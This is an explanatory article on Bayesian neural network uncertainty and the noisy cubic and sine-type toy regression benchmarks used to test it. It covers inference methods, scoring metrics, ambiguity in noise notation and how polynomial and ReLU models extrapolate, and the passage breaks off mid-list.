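# Toy regression benchmarks for Bayesian neural network uncertainty and verification

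## What is a Bayesian neural network, and how can its uncertainty be tested?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of single values. Many settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well, and a BNN uses all of them to make a prediction. The more their outputs differ, the wider the range it gives around the prediction. These ranges help people in fields such as medicine, driving and physics judge how far to rely on a prediction. Checking the ranges against real measurements is hard, so researchers often test their methods on small artificial problems where they know the right answer because they chose it, especially points from the curve y = x³ with random noise added.

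Bayesian neural networks are older than modern deep learning. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) credits David MacKay's 1992 work and Radford Neal's 1995 work with first developing them.

### From weights to predictions

Regression means predicting a number from other numbers, such as the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients. The data $\mathcal{D}$ are $N$ pairs of an input $x_n$ and an outcome $y_n$. The usual assumption is that each outcome equals an unknown function of the input plus noise, $y_n = f(x_n) + \epsilon_n$. In most of what follows, the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$.

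A feed-forward network approximates the unknown function by passing the input through layers of simple units. With a single input and one hidden layer of 50 units, the whole network is

$$f(x; w) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{50} v_j \, \max(0,\; u_j x + b_j).$$

The operation $\max(0, \cdot)$, called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each unit contributes a line with one kink, so the network's output is a chain of straight segments with at most 50 kinks. The symbol $w$ stands for all 151 of the network's adjustable numbers, referred to here as its weights. Yao, Pan and colleagues ran their regression experiments on networks of this size in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (2019).

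Ordinary training looks for one setting of $w$ that fits the data well and throws the rest away. Bayesian training starts instead from a prior, a distribution over the weights that holds before any data arrive. A common choice gives every weight its own Gaussian with mean zero:

$$p(w) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}(w_i;\, 0,\, s^2),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(a; m, v)$ is the height at $a$ of a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $v$. Nobody has an opinion about the seventeenth weight of a network. What the prior really fixes is a distribution over curves: a random draw of $w$ gives a random kinked line, and a larger $s$ gives steeper ones.

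The likelihood measures how probable the observed outcomes are under a given setting of the weights. For Gaussian noise it is

$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}(y_n;\, f(x_n; w),\, \sigma^2).$$

Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution over weights after the update on the data:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

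A setting of the weights gets high posterior probability if the function it produces passes near the data points and the prior did not make that setting too unlikely. The prior strongly influences the posterior when there are few data points (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*), and toy problems usually have few.

The predictive distribution for the outcome $y_*$ at a new input $x_*$ averages the forecasts of all settings of the weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

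$$p(y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y_* \mid x_*, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

In practice, a computer draws a finite number of weight settings from the posterior or an approximation of it, runs the network once with each setting, and averages the outputs. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software package for such methods, uses 100 draws.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

A wide predictive distribution can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data and would remain even if someone handed over the true function. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the function itself, which more data or a better model could reduce. For $K$ sampled networks, where network $k$ gives a mean $f_k(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma_k^2(x)$, Haußmann and colleagues write the total variance as

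$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{total}}(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_k^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(f_k(x) - \hat\mu(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

with $\hat\mu(x)$ the average of the $K$ means. The aleatoric part is the mean of the variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of the means.

Here are invented numbers for three sampled networks, at one input close to the training data and another far from it.

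| | Mean, near the data | Mean, far from the data | Noise variance, both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 6 | −3 | 8 |
| Network B | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Network C | 12 | 21 | 13 |

Near the data, the average prediction is 9 and the aleatoric part is (8 + 9 + 13)/3 = 10. The three means differ from their average by −3, 0 and 3, so the epistemic part is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. The total variance is 16 and the standard deviation is 4. Far from the data, the average prediction and the aleatoric part are unchanged, but the means differ from their average by −12, 0 and 12, so the epistemic part rises to 96. The standard deviation rises to about 10.3, entirely because the networks' means are further apart.

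Some papers, including *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020), divide by $K - 1$ instead of $K$ in the epistemic part. This changes 6 to 9 with three networks but makes a negligible difference with 100. Many experiments on artificial data give the network the true noise variance. Every sampled network then has the same $\sigma^2$, and only the epistemic part needs to be estimated.

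The two kinds of uncertainty are less distinct than the formula suggests. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, because the same scatter can count as noise under one choice of model and inputs and as ignorance under another. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is random under a model that ignores the details of the throw but could in principle be predicted by a model that included them. An artificial task largely removes this ambiguity, because the noise is whatever its designer added to the curve.

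### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

Everything so far depends on $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$, and nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. The obstacle is the denominator in Bayes' rule, known as the evidence:

$$p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

This is an integral over every weight. For a model that is linear in its weights, with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the answer is a short formula. The kinks in a neural network make that formula invalid. Trying just ten values for each of 151 weights would take 10¹⁵¹ evaluations, so brute force is impractical too. *VERaiPHY* (2026), part of a review series on machine learning in physics, gives the same two reasons for the difficulty, high dimension and nonlinearity. The posterior also has many separate peaks. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights leaves the function unchanged,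 so each peak has many copies.

Researchers therefore use approximate inference, which is any method that replaces the exact posterior with something computable. A few of these methods recur in the toy experiments.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose valleys are the regions of high posterior probability. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a series of small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that ensures the visited positions are, in the long run, samples from the exact posterior. Running it long enough takes a lot of computation. Yao and colleagues used 50,000 iterations of 100 steps each, or five million passes over a training set of about 80 points.

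That guarantee makes HMC the usual reference on small problems, though a finite run can still be inaccurate. One check is to run HMC again from a different starting point and compare the predictions. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) describes two runs from different random starts on a one-dimensional artificial regression problem, which gave almost identical predictions.

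Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own independent distribution, usually Gaussian. It adjusts the means and variances to bring the product of these distributions as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The method is fast, although it doubles the number of values to train, but it ignores every dependence between weights. In *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) expect this to make the overall uncertainty too small.

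The Laplace approximation first trains the network in the ordinary way to find a peak of the posterior. It then fits a Gaussian at that peak, wider in directions where the peak is flatter, and leaves out any other peaks.

Dropout randomly disables units of a neural network at each training step to keep it from fitting the data too closely. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on at prediction time, runs the network many times on the same input, and treats the spread of the outputs as epistemic uncertainty. The user picks or tunes the noise variance.

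A deep ensemble is a set of ordinary networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. The disagreement between their predictions serves as the epistemic uncertainty. Researchers dispute whether this counts as Bayesian. Arbel and colleagues describe the ensemble as a very rough sample from the posterior, and add that ensembles typically beat carefully built Bayesian methods. However, nothing forces the networks to differ, and near-identical networks show almost no disagreement.

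*Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015) set much of the testing practice that others followed. Its method, probabilistic backpropagation, also gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution, but it uses formulas to pass means and variances forward through the layers instead of drawing samples.

### How to score an uncertainty estimate

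The standard procedure holds back part of the data as a test set, here $M$ pairs, and compares the predictions with the outcomes. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the typical size of a miss, in the units of the outcome:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \bigl(y_m - \hat\mu(x_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

It takes no account of the stated uncertainty. Test log-likelihood does, since it is the average log probability density that the model gives to the held-out outcomes, and higher is better:

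$$\text{TLL} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(y_m \mid x_m, \mathcal{D}).$$

Suppose the prediction is a bell curve with mean 9 and standard deviation 4, and the outcome is 13. The score for that point is −2.81. With a standard deviation of 1 the score would be −8.92, and with a standard deviation of 20 it would be −3.93, so a standard deviation that is too small or too large lowers the score. Haußmann and colleagues explain that statisticians like this measure because its expected value is best when the predicted distribution is the true one. But a better mean also improves the score. If the mean moves to 13 and the standard deviation stays at 4, the score rises to −2.31, although the uncertainty estimate has not changed.

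In a well-known result, Monte Carlo dropout matched or beat two older methods in log-likelihood on ten public datasets, but it also had lower RMSE on nine of them. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) point out in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* that its advantage may therefore have come from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates.

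Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the model's prediction intervals. A 95% interval typically runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the predictive distribution and should contain about 95 of every 100 outcomes. Because very wide intervals can achieve high coverage without being informative, researchers also report average interval width and prefer narrower intervals when coverage is correct.

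Average coverage can still look right when the intervals are wrong at individual inputs. Sluijterman and colleagues construct a case where the noise varies with the input but the model assumes it is constant. The model's 68% intervals contain 65% of the points, but they are too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others. Coverage also depends on where the test points lie. In a one-dimensional example by Haußmann and colleagues, four methods had close to the nominal coverage inside the range of the training data, but all four clearly missed it when the test included points outside that range.

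### What real data leave out

All these scores compare predictions with outcomes, because a real dataset doesn't include the true function or the noise level. In the worked example, the total variance of 16 was made up of 10 for noise and 6 for lack of knowledge. A method that attributed 6 to noise and 10 to lack of knowledge would give the same interval at that input, and no one could tell from outcomes there which split was right. This may not matter to someone who only wants to forecast the next measurement, but it matters to a physicist who cares about the law behind the noisy measurements, and to anyone who wants to use high epistemic uncertainty as a warning that an input is unlike the training data.

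Testing epistemic uncertainty directly means measuring how often an interval for the function itself contains the true function, which requires a known function and many datasets. Sluijterman and colleagues show why many datasets are needed with the line $f(x) = ax$, where only the slope $a$ is unknown. If an interval for the slope contains the true slope, the resulting band contains the true line at every input; otherwise, it misses the line everywhere except at the origin. Coverage across inputs on a single dataset is therefore either 100% or practically zero, even for a procedure whose intervals contain the true slope in exactly 95% of datasets. Real problems usually supply one dataset, but a simulation can generate as many as needed to check coverage at each input separately.

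Real data do not provide the exact posterior either. Yao and colleagues stress that a high test log-likelihood shows only that the predictions fit the test data. If the model is badly chosen, its exact posterior can score worse than a poor approximation, so the score does not separate the quality of the model from the quality of the inference. On a network small enough for HMC, researchers can compare an approximation directly with a near-exact posterior.

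So there are good reasons to use synthetic data. Particle physicists also generate many synthetic datasets from a known reference model and repeat their whole analysis on each. Machine learning researchers agree less on procedure. Arbel and colleagues found no consensus on which datasets or metrics to use for judging BNNs.

A test, even on invented data, covers only the inputs and weight samples that someone tried. Verification aims to prove bounds on the network's behaviour over a whole region of inputs. For a BNN, it also aims to bound the probability that a network drawn from the posterior stays within safe limits in that region.

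## What is the noisy cubic task, and why is it used?

The noisy cubic task is regression on a few points from the curve y = x³ plus Gaussian noise, usually with x between −4 and 4. It goes back to Hernández-Lobato and Adams, who used it in 2015 to test probabilistic backpropagation (PBP). They drew 20 inputs uniformly at random from [−4, 4] and computed each outcome as

$$y_n = x_n^3 + \epsilon_n, \qquad \epsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 9).$$

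The 9 is a variance, so the noise has a standard deviation of 3. This is small compared with the curve's full range of −64 to 64, but not near the center. Between about −1.44 and 1.44 the cubic stays within 3 of zero, so the roughly seven of 20 points that fall there show little except that the curve is flat. Near the ends, the lack of data matters much more than the noise. The largest of 20 random inputs is on average about 3.62, where the cubic is 47, and the curve rises another 17 by x = 4. A model therefore has to extrapolate a little even inside the nominal range.

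### The 2015 experiment

Hernández-Lobato and Adams trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units using each of three methods, with 40 passes over the data per method. The methods were PBP, a variational method that Alex Graves published in 2011, and ordinary backpropagation, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. For reference, they also ran HMC on the same problem and drew 30,000 samples from the posterior.

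PBP gives every weight a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$. For each data point, the forward pass replaces the true distribution at every layer with Gaussians of the same mean and variance, which yields a Gaussian forecast for $y$ at the output. The height of that forecast at the observed outcome is $Z$. PBP then works backwards through the layers to find $g$ and $h$, the rates at which $\log Z$ changes with $m$ and with $v$, and updates each weight:

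$$m^{\text{new}} = m + v g, \qquad v^{\text{new}} = v - v^2 (g^2 - 2h).$$

In a simple model, $y$ is a single weight plus noise of variance 1. If the weight starts with mean 0 and variance 1, the forecast for $y$ has mean 0 and variance 2. If the outcome is 2, then $g$ is 1 and $h$ is 1/4, so the weight's new mean is 1 and its new variance is 1/2. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. In a network, the forward pass is only approximate, so the update is too.

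PBP is poorly suited to a dataset this small in two ways. First, it treats each pass over the data as new data, so 40 passes over 20 points count as 800 observations. Hernández-Lobato and Adams warn that too many passes can make the variances too small. Second, PBP estimates the noise level rather than being given it, and its prior for the noise carries the weight of 12 observations. They chose that prior for large datasets, where 12 observations have little effect. The prior assumes noise about as large as the spread of the outcomes, which on the cubic is a standard deviation of about 24. If the toy run kept this standard setting, the prior pulled the noise estimate well above the true value of 3.

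A figure shows each method's mean prediction with a band of three standard deviations either side. PBP and backpropagation came much closer to HMC than the variational method did. They looked about equally good, although backpropagation needed an automated search for its settings and PBP did not. The paper gives no numerical score for this comparison. The tie is odd as a finding about uncertainty, because backpropagation ends with one setting of the weights and so has no epistemic uncertainty. If it matched PBP, the fit of the mean curve probably counted heavily in the comparison.

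### Later versions

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) soon reused the task's 20 points and network in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* to argue for two design choices, learning a variance and using an ensemble. A common shortcut at the time was to train several networks to minimise squared error and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty. They compared this with networks that output both a mean and a variance and are trained on the log-likelihood. Four plots showed five networks trained with the shortcut, one network with a learned variance, the same network with adversarial training (extra training points shifted slightly in the direction that most increases the loss), and an ensemble of five. They concluded that learning the variance helped, and that the ensemble helped most far from the data. The comparison slightly favours their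 method because disagreement between networks leaves out the noise. A band built from disagreement alone would be too narrow for new observations even if it described the uncertainty about the curve perfectly.

In *SLANG*, Mishkin, Nielsen and colleagues (2018) used 30 points and only 10 hidden units. They compared SLANG, a variational method that retains some of the dependence between weights, with Bayes by Backprop, a mean-field method. Both gave wider bands away from the data. With so few units, the straight pieces of the network's fitted function are visible, and SLANG's band was smoother where they join. However, SLANG's training did not reliably converge on this dataset, so Mishkin and colleagues chose the model with the best training objective. They suspected that one of their approximations was the cause. They add in their conclusion that existing benchmarks are not enough to establish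 the quality of approximate inference in deep models.

*Bayesian Predictive Coding* (Tschantz, Koudahl and colleagues, 2025), which adapts a theory of learning in the brain to BNNs, uses a different design. They drew half the inputs from [−5, −3] and half from [3, 5], leaving a six-unit gap that makes the task a test of in-between uncertainty. They plotted functions drawn from their approximate posterior and took the plot as confirmation that the method captures epistemic uncertainty. They did not run HMC, which would have shown how far apart the functions should have been.

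Liu and Wang (2024), in *Implicit Generative Prior for Bayesian Neural Networks*, changed the curve to x³ + 2x + 3 and ran the task with 10 points and then with 100. Comparing the two runs is useful because epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data, and it did in their plots.

| Source | Points | Training inputs | Noise as written | Gap | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernández-Lobato and Adams | 20 | [−4, 4] | N(0, 9) | None | 1 layer of 100 units |
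| Lakshminarayanan and colleagues | 20 | [−4, 4] | N(0, 3²) | None | 1 layer of 100 units |
| Mishkin and colleagues | 30 | [−4, 4] | N(0, 9) | None | 1 layer of 10 units |
| Liu and Wang (x³ + 2x + 3) | 10 or 100 | [−4, 4] | N(0, 9) | None | Layers of 100 and 50 units |
| Tschantz and colleagues | Not stated | [−5, −3] and [3, 5] | N(0, 9) | −3 to 3 | 1 layer of 100 units |
| *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* | 20 | [−4, 4] | N(0, 3²) | None | Tensor network of rank 2 |

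The last row is *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026), whose model isn't a neural network. The paper also includes a BNN with a Laplace approximation for comparison, and this BNN behaved well among the training points but not beyond them. Two other papers use the cubic for different purposes. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) tests whether a band still encloses the observations far outside the training range. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) adds noise only between −2 and 2 and increases it from left to right, so that noise and lack of knowledge appear in different places. A tutorial for *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a library for uncertainty estimation, uses y = x³ to teach deep evidential regression, in which a single network outputs the parameters of a distribution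 over means and variances.

These experiments use the same curve, but they are hardly one benchmark. A network with 10 units has a different prior over functions from one with 100, and leaving a gap in the middle of the data tests something different from leaving out one end. Even two papers with identical settings will usually have different data, because the points are drawn at random, and with only 20 points the draw can visibly affect the plot.

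### The sine-type task

The main alternative is equally old. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, introduced Bayes by Backprop and illustrated it with

$$y = u + 0.3\,\bigl[\sin(2\pi u) + \sin(4\pi u)\bigr], \qquad u = x + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 0.02).$$

The evidence was again a pair of plots. Where there were no data, the Bayesian network's intervals widened, while an ordinary network settled on one curve and its variance fell to zero.

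Several groups still use this curve. *On weight and variance uncertainty in neural networks for regression tasks* (2025) raises the wave height from 0.3 to 2, trains on 800 points with x between −0.1 and 0.6, and tests on 200 points from the wider range −0.25 to 0.85. It also repeats the simulation ten times and measures coverage, which is more than most of the cubic experiments do. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same two ranges, with 1,024 training points and a network that has two layers of 100 units.

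A wavy curve is harder to fit than a cubic, and with hundreds of points the difficulty comes more from its shape than from a shortage of data. It also stays close to the line y = x outside the training range, so a confident wrong prediction there has a smaller error than on a cubic. A constant noise level is correct for the cubic but not for the wavy curve, where the noise shifts the input and so moves the outcome a lot where the curve is steep. If $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard deviation of the outcomes is about 0.13 at x = 0 but below 0.02 near x = 0.17. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* nevertheless fixes the model's noise at 0.02 everywhere.

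### Variance or standard deviation?

Statistics textbooks usually write a Gaussian as N(mean, variance), but random number functions in most programming languages take the standard deviation. Someone who copies N(0, 9) from a paper into code can easily produce noise with a standard deviation of 9 instead of 3.

In N(0, 9), the context usually makes clear that 9 is the variance. Hernández-Lobato and Adams define it as a variance, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues write it as 3². Liu and Wang must also mean a variance, because they write N(0, 9) for their cubic and N(0, 0.02²) for a sine curve in the same passage. N(0, 3) and N(0, 5) are more ambiguous, because the second number could be a variance or a standard deviation. The table shows what each reading implies. The score is the expected test log-likelihood of a perfect model, one that knows both the curve and the noise.

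| Notation | Standard deviation, if the number is a variance | Best score | Standard deviation, if it already is one | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 3) | 1.73 | −1.97 | 3 | −2.52 |
| N(0, 5) | 2.24 | −2.22 | 5 | −3.03 |
| N(0, 9) | 3 | −2.52 | 9 | −3.62 |

Reading the 3 in N(0, 3) as a variance rather than a standard deviation changes the best achievable average log-likelihood by 0.55. For comparison, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues list PBP at −2.57 and Monte Carlo dropout at −2.46 on the Boston housing data, a standard real benchmark, which is a gap of 0.11. Log-likelihoods from two cubic papers are not comparable unless both state the noise clearly. Giving a model the wrong noise value also distorts its coverage. If the noise has a standard deviation of 9 and the model assumes 3, its 95% intervals will contain only about 49% of new outcomes even if its curve is perfect, and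 readers may wrongly attribute the error to the inference method.

The sine-type task is a real example. Blundell and colleagues define the second number in N(0, 0.02) as a variance elsewhere in their paper, which makes the standard deviation of $\epsilon$ about 0.14. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* presents its experiment as a reproduction but writes N(0, 0.02²), which makes the standard deviation 0.02 and the variance 50 times smaller. Blundell and colleagues may have meant a standard deviation, and the reproduction may match their code. The choice also changes the true mean curve, because noise inside a sine averages its peaks with its troughs. The amplitude of the faster wave in that curve falls from 0.3 to about 0.06 with the larger noise, but only to 0.29 with the smaller.

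*Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* has a similar ambiguity in a sentence that describes the "variance" as increasing to 20 but uses σ, the usual symbol for a standard deviation. The paper's plots compare σ with the width of the band, which suggests that σ is a standard deviation.

### Why researchers choose the cubic

The most obvious advantage of the noisy cubic task is that the true function is known and has one input and one output. A single plot can therefore show the data, the true curve and the model's uncertainty band, which makes it easy to spot predictions that are wrong but have a narrow band. The designer can also give the model the true noise level, as *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* does.

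The networks are also small. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has 301 weights, few enough for a long HMC run. A plain network for recognising handwritten digits can have 1.3 million, by Liu and Wang's count.

The task's small size also makes it fast to run. Most methods fit 20 points in seconds or minutes, so a researcher can try many settings in an afternoon. On real datasets, PBP took 12 seconds for 308 rows and 6,119 seconds for 515,345 rows. The variational method took more than 39 hours on the larger dataset, including the search for its settings. Tschantz and colleagues ran all their experiments on consumer processors.

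A less obvious reason is that the cubic rises steeply outside the training range, which exposes overconfidence that might go unnoticed on a gently curving function. It grows from 64 at x = 4 to 125 at x = 5 and 216 at x = 6, while a ReLU network's prediction is linear beyond its last kink. Suppose a network has learned the curve perfectly up to x = 4 and continues along the tangent, which has slope 48. It predicts 160 at x = 6 and misses by 56, almost 19 standard deviations of the noise. If its stated standard deviation is 3, its log score at that point is about −176. If it is 40, the score is −5.6.

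But the penalty is much smaller for overestimating uncertainty than for underestimating it. A model with a standard deviation of 400 would score −6.9 at the same point, only slightly worse than one with the sensible value of 40. Plots also make overestimates easy to miss, since a band that widens outside the data looks reasonable whatever its width.

The training points do not determine how wide the uncertainty band should be outside their range. Haußmann and colleagues make this point with their one-dimensional example, which includes a Gaussian process, a model that puts its prior directly on functions and, with Gaussian noise, has an exact posterior given by a short formula. Its kernel, the rule for how strongly values at different inputs are related, explicitly sets how it extrapolates. In a neural network, the corresponding assumptions are implicit in the architecture, the training objective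 and the approximation to the posterior. Two bands may therefore differ at x = 6 because the models have different priors, even if inference is correct in both.

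## How uncertain should a model be about a cubic?

Polynomial regression makes it possible to calculate how much the right error bar depends on the model. A polynomial of degree $d$ curves as $x$ changes, but it is linear in its weights:

$$f(x; w) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} w_k x^k = \phi(x)^\top w, \qquad \phi(x) = (1, x, x^2, \dots, x^d)^\top.$$

With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the model's exact posterior is a short formula, so approximation error cannot explain an uncertainty band that looks too narrow or too wide.

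### The exact answer for a polynomial

Suppose each weight has the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, s^2)$ and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is known. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are $\phi(x_1)^\top, \dots, \phi(x_N)^\top$, and let $\mathbf{y}$ be the list of outcomes. The posterior is Gaussian, with covariance and mean

$$\Sigma = \left(\frac{\Phi^\top \Phi}{\sigma^2} + \frac{I}{s^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \Sigma\, \Phi^\top \mathbf{y}.$$

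The predictive distribution at a new input $x_*$ is

$$y_* \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\phi(x_*)^\top \mu,\;\; \sigma^2 + \phi(x_*)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x_*)\bigr).$$

In the variance, $\sigma^2$ is the aleatoric part and the other term is the epistemic part. The outcomes $\mathbf{y}$ appear in $\mu$ but not in $\Sigma$, so once the noise level is fixed, even a very poor fit does not widen the band. The width then depends only on where the inputs lie, which powers of $x$ the model includes, and the prior.

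The following numbers are the author's own illustration, not a published result. The calculation uses 20 inputs spread evenly over [−4, 4], noise with a standard deviation of 3, and a flat prior, obtained by letting $s$ grow until the term $I/s^2$ vanishes.

The matrix is easiest to invert after a change of features. The Legendre polynomials begin with $P_0(u) = 1$, $P_1(u) = u$, $P_2(u) = (3u^2 - 1)/2$ and $P_3(u) = (5u^3 - 3u)/2$. If $u$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the product of two different Legendre polynomials averages zero, and the square of $P_k$ averages $1/(2k+1)$. Any polynomial in $x$ is also a sum of the terms $\sqrt{2k+1}\,P_k(x/4)$, so using these as features leaves the model unchanged under a flat prior. But $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is now close to $N$ times the identity matrix, and the epistemic variance becomes

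$$v(x) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{d} (2k+1)\, P_k(x/4)^2 = \frac{9}{20} \sum_{k=0}^{d} (2k+1)\, P_k(x/4)^2.$$

People who design experiments use the same kind of sum to decide where to take measurements. *Approximate Optimal Designs for Multivariate Polynomial Regression* (2017) calls it the Christoffel polynomial and describes it as the variance function of the regression.

At x = 6, the argument $x/4$ is 1.5, and the first four Legendre polynomials equal 1, 1.5, 2.875 and 6.1875. Their weighted squares are 1, 6.75, 41.3 and 268.0, which add up to 317. Multiplying by 9/20 gives a variance of 143 and a standard deviation of about 12. A fifth-degree model has two more terms, 1,786 and 12,039, which raise the standard deviation to about 80.

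| Model | Weights | Epistemic standard deviation at x = 0 | At x = 4 | At x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a x^3$ only | 1 | 0 | 1.8 | 6 |
| Cubic | 4 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 12 |
| Fifth degree | 6 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 80 |

The sum treats the inputs as continuously spread. For 20 points spaced 0.4 apart from −3.8 to 3.8, the matrix formula gives 12.2 for the cubic model at x = 6 and 86 for the fifth-degree model.

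All three models contain the true curve, and each error bar is correct for its own model. The last two error bars differ by a factor of almost seven at x = 6 because of very small uncertainties in the extra weights. The 20 points determine the coefficient of $x^5$ with a standard deviation of about 0.017. An error of that size barely matters among the training points, because the lower powers can compensate for it. At x = 6 they no longer do, and the curve moves by about 74. The fifth-degree model would need roughly 890 points in the same range to have the same error bar at x = 6 as the cubic model has with 20.

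Choosing a polynomial's degree also means choosing a prior. A cubic model is a fifth-degree model whose prior fixes the two highest-order coefficients at zero. Giving those two coefficients Gaussian priors with a standard deviation of 0.01, while keeping flat priors on the others, produces an error bar of about 40 at x = 6. The same prior changes the error bar at x = 4 only from 4.0 to 3.0, so a plot of the training range would hardly show its effect. A prior standard deviation of 1 on the two coefficients is practically flat here, and the error bar at x = 6 stays near 80.

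With a flat prior and known noise, the 95% interval for the function contains the true cubic in exactly 95% of datasets, at every input, for all three models in the table. We therefore can't use coverage to decide which model is right. At x = 6, the intervals extend about 12, 23 and 156 on either side of the mean. The usual advice is to prefer the narrowest interval with correct coverage, which here means choosing the model with one weight. But someone who has only the 20 points doesn't know that the true curve has that form.

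Leaving out necessary powers is much worse than including unnecessary ones. A straight line fitted to the same data has a slope of about 9.6 and predicts about 58 at x = 6, where the true value is 216. The epistemic standard deviation there is 1.9, so the prediction is off by more than 80 standard deviations, even though the inference is exact. Estimating the noise from the poor fit would raise the standard deviation to about 6.3, which is still far too small.

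### Why a ReLU network extrapolates differently

A ReLU network cannot keep curving outside the data. As in the earlier example, following the tangent from x = 4 takes it to 160 at x = 6 instead of 216. In general, the gap between the cubic and this tangent is

$$x^3 - (48x - 128) = (x - 4)^2 (x + 8),$$

or 256 at x = 8 and 648 at x = 10.

A Bayesian version averages over many networks, but averaging does not add the missing curvature. Suppose every sampled network has its last kink before x = 4. Beyond that point, each network is a straight line, equal to its value at 4 plus $(x - 4)$ times its final slope. The variance across networks is then a quadratic function of $x$, and the standard deviation eventually grows in proportion to distance. A band with a standard deviation of $20(x - 4)$ would look reasonable at x = 6, where the miss is 1.4 standard deviations, but by x = 10 the miss is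 5.4 standard deviations. The cubic eventually leaves any such band, however wide it is at first, because the miss grows faster than the standard deviation.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, identified this quadratic growth as a cause of overconfidence in classifiers. They extended the network with infinitely many ReLU units, whose kinks continue for ever away from the data. The variance of the added part grows with the cube of distance:

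$$k(x, x) = \frac{\tau^2}{3}\,|x|^3,$$

where $\tau^2$ sets its scale. This is enough for classification, because the network's mean output grows only linearly and the uncertainty eventually overwhelms it. It is not enough for a cubic. A variance that grows as $|x|^3$ means a standard deviation that grows as $|x|^{1.5}$, whereas the error of a straight-line extrapolation grows as $|x|^3$. The standard deviation of the cubic polynomial model also grows as $|x|^3$, so it does keep up.

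The assumption that all kinks lie inside the training range is slightly too strict for a BNN. A unit $\max(0, ux + b)$ has its kink at $-b/u$. If $u$ and $b$ have the same zero-mean Gaussian prior and the inputs are not rescaled, about 16% of kinks fall outside [−4, 4] under this prior. A network with 100 units has on average 2.5 kinks between 4 and 6. About half of those belong to units that output zero at every training input, so the likelihood does not depend on their outgoing weights, which keep their prior uncertainty. Part of the band's width at x = 6 therefore comes from the prior on these weights.

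With ordinary training, ReLU networks become nearly linear almost as soon as the training data ends. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on several nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation. They also proved that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer under idealised training, the departure from a straight line shrinks in inverse proportion to distance. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but could extrapolate linear ones when the training data covered enough directions.

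A network's activation, the operation that each hidden unit applies, affects how the network extrapolates. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted $x^2$ on [−3, 3] with three networks of 64 hidden units that differed in their activation. All three fit the training range almost exactly.

- The ReLU network continued roughly along the tangent $6x - 9$, which reaches 27 at x = 6 instead of 36.
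- The network with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.
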